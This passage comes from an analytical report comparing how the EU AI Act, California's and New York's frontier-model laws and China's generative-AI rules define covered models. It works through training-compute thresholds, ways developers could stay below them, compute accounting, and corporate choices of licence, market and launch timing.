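Many companies train an existing model further on their own data. The AI Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission considers it the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as an indicator, and treats the company as the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

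Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, this takes 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 7.2 × 10^23. A legal publisher then trains the model further on 50 billion tokens of court judgments and contracts, which takes 2.4 × 10^21 operations. To become the provider, the publisher would need to use a third of the original compute, or 2.4 × 10^23 operations, and it has used 1% of that.

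The number of parameters is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. A company that updates the whole model crosses the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, here 5 trillion. The European Commission chose a relative threshold partly because a fixed one would have caught modifications of large models that add very little data.

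If the legal publisher doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, a fallback limit applies. The limit is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model. In the example, the publisher would reach the fallback limit after about 700 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Its 50 billion tokens are well below both figures.

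For any model above the relevant threshold, the fallback is stricter than the true limit. If a developer keeps its training figures secret, its customers can therefore face duties they would not have if they knew the figures. Customers with large training budgets have a reason to ask for these figures in the contract.

A company whose modification reaches the threshold only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them, unless the original is a systemic-risk model. In that case, the Act presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the company must notify the Commission and meet the full safety duties. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold for now, but more as companies use more compute to modify models.

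The one-third rule does not affect marking. If the legal publisher sells the modified model as a chatbot under its own brand, it still has to mark the output, even though it isn't the provider of the model.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This is close to the EU definition in Article 3(63), but California's definition depends partly on what the developer designed the model to do, while the EU's depends on what the model can do.

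California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thousand times its threshold for general-purpose models. The hypothetical 120-billion-parameter model in the table above would be presumed to be a systemic-risk model in the EU but would create no duties under California's frontier law. A model at 10^26 operations could have, for example, 800 billion parameters and about 21 trillion training tokens.

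California also counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the original run and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is in scope. The law has no counterpart to the EU's one-third rule. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, enough compute of its own to meet the threshold.

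The heaviest duties also depend on revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

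The revenue test can put companies that train equally powerful models in different categories. A start-up that has raised $5 billion, trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had $80 million in revenue is a frontier developer, but not a large one. If its revenue reaches $600 million the next year, it becomes large the year after, even if it hasn't changed the model. A subsidiary with few sales of its own still counts as large if it belongs to a group with high revenue, because the law adds its affiliates' revenues.

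The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 classed developers as large if they had spent $100 million on compute. Governor Hochul agreed changes with the legislature before signing it, and the amended law uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The start-up in the example would probably have been a large developer under the original version, since training on that scale is expensive, but it is not one under the final law.

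A developer can use one calculation to find out whether both the New York and California laws cover it, but the laws impose different duties. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

Neither law uses the term "general-purpose AI", though it has appeared in state bills, including Virginia's HB 2094, which Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed in March 2025. California and New York also have no equivalent of the EU's lower tier, so the developer of an ordinary language model trained with 10^24 operations has documentation and copyright duties in the EU but none under either state's frontier law. California's separate marking rules may still apply to a product built on the model.

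### China's test is the audience

China's deep synthesis provisions, 2023 measures on generative AI, labelling measures and the AI provision in its Cybersecurity Law do not classify models by generality or training compute. The 2023 measures, like the labelling standard, apply to services open to the public, so they do not cover companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

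The filing duty covers fewer services. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only from providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023), meaning they could influence or mobilise people. The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment before any generative AI service opened to the public.

The phrase comes from older internet rules. A 2018 regulation on security assessments applies it to forums, blogs, chat groups, short-video services, livestreams and similar channels, and to any other service that lets the public express opinions or could mobilise people for particular activities. A chatbot that millions of people consult about the news fits fairly easily, while a public tool that generates wallpaper patterns does not, although its provider would have to be confident that the regulator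 agreed.

By 31 October 2026, a total of 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and functions had completed a separate registration with local offices, which is for products that directly call a model already on file. These products must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on their details page. Registration covers only direct use, so a company that retrains the model before offering it would probably have to make its own filing.

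China's regulator accepted 133 new filings in September and October, three of them for services that run on a mobile phone. A model small enough for a phone may fall below the EU's 10^23 threshold, but China's rules apply to it regardless of size if the public can use it and it could influence opinion.

A company can have different duties for the same model in different places. Suppose a firm in Hangzhou trains the 120-billion-parameter model from the table. While only its own engineers use the model, it does not have to file in China. If it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, it probably has to file, just as it would with a model a hundred times smaller. If it also offers the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties, unless it can show that the model is an exception. It could release the same model in California and New York without becoming a frontier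 developer, because its 1.08 × 10^25 operations are about a ninth of the threshold there.

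## Staying below a compute threshold

A developer that wants a strong model without the duties attached to a compute threshold has to improve the model in ways that don't count toward the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that might allow this: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, model expansion, and using more compute when the model answers a request. Engineers use all four for ordinary reasons, mostly to save money, so using one is not evidence that a developer is trying to avoid the threshold.

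Pistillo and Villalobos tested the techniques against the EU AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and a California bill, SB 1047. Biden's order has since been revoked, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The European Commission has published rules for counting compute, and California has passed a different law, so the same test would now give different results.

### More training on an existing model

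Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data, and it normally takes less than 1% of the original compute. A developer could also call a much larger training run fine-tuning. Suppose it has a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and wants one trained with 1.2 × 10^25. Training a new model from scratch would cross the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the developer instead trains the old model with another 4 × 10^24 FLOP and calls this fine-tuning, each run is below the threshold.

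Both current laws add the compute of the two runs together. Biden's order did not make clear whether to do so, and the California bill would not have counted fine-tuning of a model that started below its threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos also estimate when fine-tuning becomes retraining. A language model's prediction error falls slowly as compute rises, roughly in proportion to compute to the power of −0.15. They treat a 2% fall in error as the smallest reliable improvement, and that requires

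0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the compute, or 14.4% more.

The EU rules still leave a gap when two unconnected companies train the same model. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it, and company B trains it further with 2.6 × 10^24. B's addition is just under a third of the original compute, so by the Commission's indicator B does not become the provider of a new model, and A does not count B's training. The model has now had 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP of training, but neither company has to notify the Commission. If B uses 2.7 × 10^24 instead, it becomes a provider, has to include the compute used to train the original model, and exceeds the 10^25 threshold with a total of 1.07 × 10^25. Even the smaller addition is more than twice what Pistillo and Villalobos consider enough for a reliable improvement. It would be harder for the companies to plan this together, because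 the Commission counts development that others carry out on the provider's behalf.

Fine-tuning can also improve a model substantially while adding little to its total compute, even when all of that compute is counted. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as the original training.

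In model expansion, engineers add untrained parameters to a small trained model and then train the larger model, which learns faster because part of it already works. Published experiments saved between 20% and 76% of the compute, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. A model that would take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch takes 7.5 × 10^24 if expansion saves half, which puts it below the EU's threshold with the same abilities.

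The Commission tells providers to count the compute used to train any existing weights they build into a model, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one large model into two runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. But the total excludes the compute saved by expanding an existing model instead of training the larger one from scratch.

### Learning from another model

In distillation, a new "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two similar methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, the student learns from trained agents but may overtake them, and one student needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from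 scratch. In reincarnation, a new agent builds on the computation already spent on an earlier one. Pistillo and Villalobos take a tenfold saving in compute as a rough upper figure from these experiments, though the experiments were not designed to measure it.

A developer could distil a model that is itself below the threshold, or it could train a teacher model far above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student model.

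Pistillo and Villalobos found that the AI Act did not address either case. The guidelines the European Commission published later in 2025 address both, and they are lenient because they don't count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total. If training the teacher took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, generating private training text took 5 × 10^23 and training the student took 6 × 10^24, the student's total is 6.5 × 10^24.

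Another passage in the same guidelines supports the opposite conclusion. It treats one large pre-training run as one model and lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law-firm commentary, concludes that the original model's compute counts for distilled versions too. On that reading, the student is a version of the 3 × 10^25 model and the same duties apply to it.

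The two passages are consistent if a student with its own large pre-training run counts as a new model and a compressed copy of the teacher does not, but the guidelines don't make this distinction. A company that trains a student on somebody else's model faces less risk, because the teacher was not part of its own development work. The text of California's 2025 law on the legal database Counsel Stack mentions modifications to "a preceding foundation model", which is an odd description of a student trained from scratch.

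### More computation at the time of use

Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. A developer can use more compute at this stage by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or by generating hundreds of answers and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Most abilities level off after that, but in mathematics and coding, up to a million times the usual inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

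The philosopher Toby Ord gives a rule of thumb. In Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the capability of a model depends on powers of ten:

effective power of ten = power of ten of training compute + 0.7 × power of ten of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), although its training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold.

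Ord accepts that many techniques stop helping long before the developer uses that much inference. But OpenAI's o3 model used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, so the limit on useful inference has been rising.

Neither the EU nor California counts inference after release toward its compute threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment". The compute a provider uses for long chains of reasoning therefore counts if it produces private training data for the provider's next model, but not if it answers a customer's request. Ord thinks this is hard to fix because a training threshold sorts models into dangerous and harmless ones, whereas the amount of inference depends on how somebody uses the model.

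Using heavy inference to avoid the law is expensive because the developer pays for it again with every request, and Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that this would make commercial sense. The expense does less to prevent misuse, since a person who wants one dangerous answer does not have to serve millions of customers.

### Compute that counts but is worth more

The EU and California both count reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems, toward their compute thresholds. They give every operation equal weight, but Epoch AI argues that an operation used for reasoning training currently adds much more capability than one used for pre-training.

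Its main example compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch thinks the reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because o1-high also spends longer on each answer, and Epoch is guessing that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better example, because its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

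Writers from Google DeepMind, whose parent company trains models above the thresholds and has an interest in how regulators set them, co-wrote the article. The article still calls thresholds a reasonable way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

Ansari (2026) says in *Beyond Training* that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, because of inference, scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and memory) and the compression of capable models onto consumer hardware. Ansari still regards a compute threshold as a useful first filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) emphasises ordinary progress in algorithms, which lets developers reach the same performance with less compute every year. A developer can therefore end up below a fixed threshold, without trying to avoid it, with a model that would once have been above it.

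### What goes into the total

The same model, trained the same way, can fall above or below a compute threshold depending on which compute the developer counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for deciding what to count, which were not written for any particular law. The table compares them with the Commission's guidelines for the 10^25 threshold.

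| Principle | The Commission's position |
|---|---|
| Count all the compute and cost a developer spends on the project | Narrower: failed experiments, exploratory research and the training of teachers stay out |
| Leave out open resources that others provide free of charge | Partly the same: public synthetic data stays out, but the compute behind reused weights counts |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Partly the same: safety testing stays out, but safety training that updates the model counts |
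| Allow reasonable estimates | The same, within a 30% margin |
| Require itemised reports that somebody can audit | Weaker: providers document their method, assumptions and uncertainties |
| Set independent thresholds for cost and compute | No cost threshold |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Updates are possible, but there is no fixed timetable |

The principle on risk reduction exists because a developer close to the threshold would otherwise have a reason to do less safety work. But developers could abuse it, because much safety training also makes a model more useful. Casper and colleagues would therefore make developers justify each exclusion in the itemised report. They also want a separate cost threshold, because a developer can replace computer-generated data, which takes a lot of compute, with human-written data, which costs a lot of money but takes almost no compute.

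The table uses a hypothetical model to show how much the choices matter. The model has 100 billion parameters, and its developer pre-trains it on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. The developer also uses compute for the other items listed. The "training runs only" column sums the compute for pre-training and post-training, following Epoch AI's description of the method in Biden's order.

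| Activity | 10^24 FLOP | Training runs only | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning training | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | 0.2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abandoned training runs | 3.0 | No | No | Yes |
| Training a private teacher model | 5.0 | No | No | Yes |
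| Safety testing | 0.3 | No | No | No |
| **Total counted** | | **8.4** | **10.4** | **18.2** |

The model is below 10^25 by the first method and above it by the other two. Its developer could also bring it back below the threshold under the Commission's method by publishing the synthetic data, because compute used to generate publicly accessible data does not count. The total would fall from 10.4 to 8.4 × 10^24 and the model would be just as capable, though competitors would get the data for free. Casper and colleagues noticed a similar problem with open releases and suggest that regulators keep counting anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months.

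Generating synthetic data can take more compute than any other part of developing a model. In AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, searching for each move to generate training data took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and learning from the move took about 10^11, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

Failed experiments probably use a lot of compute too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to training its final models or serving customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants developers to leave discarded branches out of their compute counts. Casper and colleagues call this a loophole. The industry has a point, because one experiment may help ten later models and nobody has a good way to divide its compute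 between them.

Measuring compute adds uncertainty. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one based on the chips used and the other on the size of the model and its data. The two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a model at 8 × 10^24 by one method could be at 1.1 × 10^25 by the other. The Commission lets the provider choose the method.

### Whether developers have stopped short

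If developers were avoiding the thresholds, a chart of training compute should show a cluster of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 and a gap just above, much as French firms cluster at 49 employees. There are too few models for such a chart. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models that appeared to be above 10^25 and none known to be above 10^26. Fewer than 20 organisations had passed 10^25 and fewer than 40 had passed 10^24, so perhaps 20 developers were close enough below the EU's threshold to care about it.

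The best-known models are not close to the lines either:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Distance from a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 | About 3 × 10^24 | Less than a third of the EU's line |
| Llama 3 405B | About 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost four times the EU's line |
| GPT-4.5 | About 3 to 6 × 10^26 | Three to six times California's line |

The figure for Llama comes from Erben and colleagues. The others are much less certain and come from a commenter in the online discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead*, who estimated that GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as much compute as the two Chinese models. A developer that wanted the strongest possible model below the threshold would use most of the compute it allows, but DeepSeek and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, used less than a third. Meta's Llama model, released in July 2024, went well past the 10^25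 threshold, which EU negotiators had agreed on months earlier.

These estimates could not reveal a small cluster of models just below the threshold. With errors of 40% or more, a developer that deliberately stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 might appear on either side of it.

The move away from ever larger pre-training runs looks more suspicious at first. Each new GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, according to an outside estimate; OpenAI has not published the figures.

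Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the drop without mentioning regulation. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much on pre-training as on everything after it. New reasoning techniques then let them cut pre-training about tenfold with no loss of performance. In Epoch's illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while the cost of refining it stays at $2 million. OpenAI might have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and training data than it had, and Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding.

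Other analysts agree that larger runs still helped but had become a poor use of money. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow used Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to predict how GPT-4.5 would perform. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction, but a larger run wasn't the cheapest way to reach that performance.

OpenAI had little legal reason to shrink GPT-5. When the model came out in August 2025, Biden's order was no longer in force and California had not yet enacted its 10^26 threshold. The EU's threshold did apply, but to stay below it OpenAI would have had to use less than half the training compute of GPT-4, a 2023 model that outside analysts put at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. California's later law would have covered OpenAI even if GPT-5 had been smaller, because it defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has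 trained" a frontier model, and GPT-4.5 almost certainly was one.

OpenAI did not use less compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, with much of the increase going to experiments that no threshold counts. A company trying to increase capability without crossing a compute threshold would spend in the same way, so these figures don't show whether OpenAI was doing that. Savings of around $180 million on one training run are enough to explain the pattern without that motive. Epoch also predicted that GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released, would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. A company avoiding thresholds would be unlikely to return to larger runs once the laws were in force.

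The threshold's effect on smaller developers is harder to judge. Erben and colleagues expect thresholds to push the field towards methods that save compute, which is plausible for a company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But these methods also save money, so a developer would choose many of them even without a threshold.

### Chips built to fit the limit

Attempts to stay below a technical limit are much easier to see in the chips that train these models. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that had both a computing performance score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

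Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. It calculated as fast as the A100, but its connection speed was 400. Nvidia said publicly that the chip met the government's test and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. In 2023 it sold the H800 in China, a version of its next-generation H100 with the connection speed cut from 900 to 400.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped connection speed as a criterion, so any chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence, and added a limit based on performance relative to chip area. The new rules covered both Chinese versions. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored less than half the 4,800 limit but had faster memory than the H100, which helps with inference. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, but it began allowing sales again that summer.

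Nvidia almost certainly designed the A800 to stay below the limit. It sold nearly the same chip in two versions, and the one for the Chinese market had a slower connection, which took it below the limit but would not have made it a better product. Nvidia changed the chip when the rule changed.

Nvidia also had more at stake than an AI developer does. It told investors in August 2022 that about $400 million of sales in one quarter were at risk, and it might not have been able to sell a chip over the limit in China at all. A developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP can still sell its model in the EU if it does the required safety work and paperwork. Chip specifications are also public, so outsiders could compare the A800 with the A100 on the day it came out, whereas most AI developers keep their training compute secret.

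The export rules may also explain some of the low compute figures for Chinese models. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, the base for its R1 models, on 2,048 H800s. Its supply of these deliberately slowed chips was limited, so it had reason to use less compute regardless of the EU's threshold.

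## Changing the product, the role or the market instead of the model

Most AI definitions depend on more than training compute. A duty may apply only if a company offers its product in a certain place, builds the finished system, opens it to the public or releases it after a certain date. A company can therefore fall outside a law without changing its model. Outsiders can see these changes more easily than training compute, because companies publish their licences, launch dates and lists of countries.

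### Leaving out the EU

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, but not in the EU. Its stated reason was "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Meta then wrote the exclusion into its terms for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* gives no rights to the multimodal models to people domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. They may still use other companies' products that contain the models.

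The exclusion still allows a lot of European use. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may build a product on multimodal Llama, sell it to Europeans and have staff in its EU offices work on it. A start-up in Boston can therefore put the model in an app for Spanish customers, which a start-up in Madrid can't do. An engineer in Madrid may use the model at work for an American employer, but not for a hobby project.

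The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models cover cases where a developer outside the EU supplies a model to an app company, also outside the EU, that launches a product that uses it in the EU. The model then counts as being on the EU market and the developer is its provider, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU, including inside other companies' products. If it has, the app company becomes the provider and owes documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary for a model it did not train.

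Meta's terms would probably fail this test, because they expressly let the Boston start-up sell in the EU. Tencent (2025) went further with its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0, whose licence states that it does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Even so, Tencent published the model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that people in Europe can use. The Commission counts uploading a model for direct download on the EU market as placing it on that market. It does not explain whether a licence clause is enough to exclude the EU if people there can still download the model.

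A company that keeps its tool out of the EU may also have to keep the tool's output out to avoid the marking duty in Article 50. The European Commission's guidelines apply that duty to foreign providers whose systems' output is used in the EU, although incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use is not enough by itself. A foreign advertiser that posts a deepfake on the open internet has to label it, because the Commission considers it foreseeable that people in the EU will see it.

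### Which law kept the product out

The AI Act is probably not the main reason for the Llama exclusion. A text-only model of that size is as much a general-purpose model as a multimodal one, so a company avoiding the Act would have withheld both, but Meta withheld only the multimodal models. The exclusion would also do little to remove Meta's duties, because Meta remains the provider whenever a foreign customer sells in the EU.

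Data protection law fits the timing better. In June 2024, a month before the announcement, Meta paused its plan to train on European users' public posts at the request of the Irish data protection regulator. According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company policies, the Llama 4 training data includes publicly shared Instagram and Facebook posts. Photos of identifiable people raise particular privacy problems, which could explain why Meta treated image models differently. But written posts are personal data too, so data protection law does not fully explain the difference.

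Meta's later conduct is also some evidence against the AI Act as the explanation. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives 8 April 2026 as the date it placed Muse Spark, its next main model, on the EU market, eight months after the Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply. The comparison is imperfect because Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights, and so had more control over how Europeans used it.

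The Act may still have played a part in 2024, since "regulatory environment" is broad enough to include it. Meta also had a reason to blame European rules in general, because it was campaigning against them. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

Competition law has also kept AI products out of Europe. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, from iPhones in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open their products to competitors. Apple brought the features to European iPhones in spring 2025, before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began. The delay and its end were unrelated to how the EU defines AI.

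Tencent's list of countries is harder to explain. The UK has no general AI law, so the AI Act cannot account for the whole list. All three places have strict data protection laws, but Tencent's licence gives no reason for the list.

### Supplying the model and leaving the duty to the customer

Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them. The marking duty therefore falls on a company that turns an image model's weights into an app, not on a developer that publishes only the weights. The European Commission still encourages model developers to build in marking, because it makes compliance easier for their customers.

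A developer that adds an interface to its model and gives the resulting image generator away under an open-source licence must mark the generator's output. The Act exempts many open-source systems from other requirements, but not from Article 50. Leaving out the interface, a fairly small piece of software, can therefore move the marking duty from the developer to its customers. The developer would still have the separate duties for general-purpose models if its model is general enough.

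Meta's model card for Llama 4, which describes the model and its limits, makes customers responsible for safety testing and tuning in their own applications. ConductAtlas notes that customers also take on responsibility if they go beyond the 12 supported languages or five images per request. Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025, 16 months before the marking duty began, and had released earlier Llama models in much the same way. The duty therefore did not cause this arrangement, although Meta benefits from it. The model card also does not determine who is a provider in law, because the authorities apply the Act's definitions regardless of the card's wording.

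A developer can also choose customers who have no duties of their own. If an app's users are all private individuals, none of them has to label a deepfake. The app's provider must still mark the output, but it has less reason to build labelling tools than a company that sells to advertising agencies.

Businesses can't easily use this exclusion by having individuals post for them. The Commission treats employees who follow a company's instructions as part of the company, and a company remains the deployer when freelancers operate the system under its control. Anyone who regularly earns money from an activity is acting professionally, so an influencer who makes a living from posting realistic fakes of a singer has to label them, although a fan who posts one doesn't.

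### Licences that fall short of open source

The AI Act's exemption for open-source models gave Meta an obvious reason to change its licence, but Meta kept the few conditions that stopped its smaller Llama models from qualifying. Its FAQ calls the Llama terms a "bespoke commercial license". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not recognise the Llama 4 licence, according to the OSAI Index, a European directory that rates how open AI models are. Contributors to the OSI's forum, in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, accused Meta of "open washing" and pointed to the exclusion of Europeans.

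The exclusion would disqualify the multimodal models even without Meta's extra conditions for very large companies, because the European Commission requires that anyone interested can obtain the model freely. Providers may verify users for security reasons, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates by country of origin.

Meta kept commercial conditions in its next open release. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets "many developers" use the model for free. If larger users have to pay, the model does not qualify for the exemption.

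Meta has little to gain from qualifying, because the exemption mainly saves paperwork. It also means foreign providers don't need an EU representative, but Meta already acts through an Irish company, which the Muse Spark training summary names as the provider.

The largest models cannot qualify at all. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the exemption ends where systemic risk begins, which is where leading models tend to fall. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Counting only the active ones, the usual formula gives

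10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.2 × 10^10) ≈ 4 × 10^13

The model would therefore cross the systemic-risk threshold after about 40 trillion training tokens, before any reasoning training. If Meta used that much, no licence wording could have qualified the model for the exemption, so Meta was free to choose its terms for commercial reasons.

Some developers use licences that meet the Commission's conditions. In January 2025, six months before the EU duties began, DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. But DeepSeek was also trying to win developers away from larger American rivals, and a permissive licence helps with that regardless of the law.

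### Business-only services and unlabelled output in China

China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover only services open to the public, so a company can sell the same model to businesses for internal use without coming under them. A bank that uses a chatbot to help staff search documents is not covered, and neither is the chatbot's supplier. If the bank then opens the chatbot to customers, the service becomes public, and the bank may have to register it or make its own filing.

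Alibaba's first chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen, followed this order. The company invited business customers to test it in April 2023 and opened it to the public that September, after the authorities had cleared it and about a month after the measures took effect. This sequence fits the legal distinction between business and public use, but software companies often test new products with business customers first, and the measures were still a draft in April 2023.

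Chinese law also lets a provider offer a version of its product without visible labels. A film editor may not crop the label out, but since September 2025 has been able to ask the provider for an unlabelled file. The provider can supply it once the user agreement makes the editor responsible for labelling, and must keep a log of the request for at least six months.

This route moves the duty to label from the provider to a user whom the authorities can trace. The provider can then legally sell output without a visible label, at little extra cost if it already has user accounts and logs. However, the provider may delete the log entry before the clip is published, for example if the editor requests it in January and posts it in August. The hidden label would still show which service made the clip, unless someone had stripped the metadata.

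The Chinese regulator wrote both limits into the rules on purpose, one to leave industrial and research uses alone and the other to serve customers who need clean files. A company that uses them is doing what the drafters expected rather than exploiting a loophole.

### Releasing before the cut-off

The four-month grace period for marking covered only generative systems on the EU market before 2 August 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains, so a developer that launched on 3 August got none of it. EU negotiators had agreed the deal on 7 May, which left developers less than three months to react. They had time to bring forward the launch of a nearly finished product, but not to build a new one.

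Meta (2026) had published an EU training summary for its image generator, Muse Image, by 21 July, which suggests that it released the model before the cut-off. The summary does not explain the timing, and Meta was launching a whole family of models that year, so the summer release need not have had a legal reason.

The benefit was also small for companies that sell in both the EU and California. California's duty to put hidden marks in images, video and audio began on 2 August without a similar grace period, so a popular image generator available in both places needed a marking system by then anyway. The EU's extra months mattered more for text, which California does not cover, and for products that Californians could not use.

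Providers of general-purpose models could gain much more from launching early, because models on the market before 2 August 2025 have two extra years to comply. Yet Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so these launches show no sign of a rush to beat the cut-off. The companies had no reason to hurry if they built these models on earlier pre-training runs whose models were already on the market, because the later deadline would still apply. Otherwise, launching a few days earlier would have given them two more years to comply.

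The Article 50 guidelines leave another timing gap that affects publishers. For text on matters of public interest, the date of publication counts, so an article generated in July 2026 needs a label if it is published unreviewed in September. For deepfakes, the European Commission goes by the date of creation and requires no label on those made before 2 August. On a plain reading, an agency could generate a stock of realistic videos in July and still run them without labels in December. The Commission only encourages publishers to label these earlier deepfakes.

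### Grok

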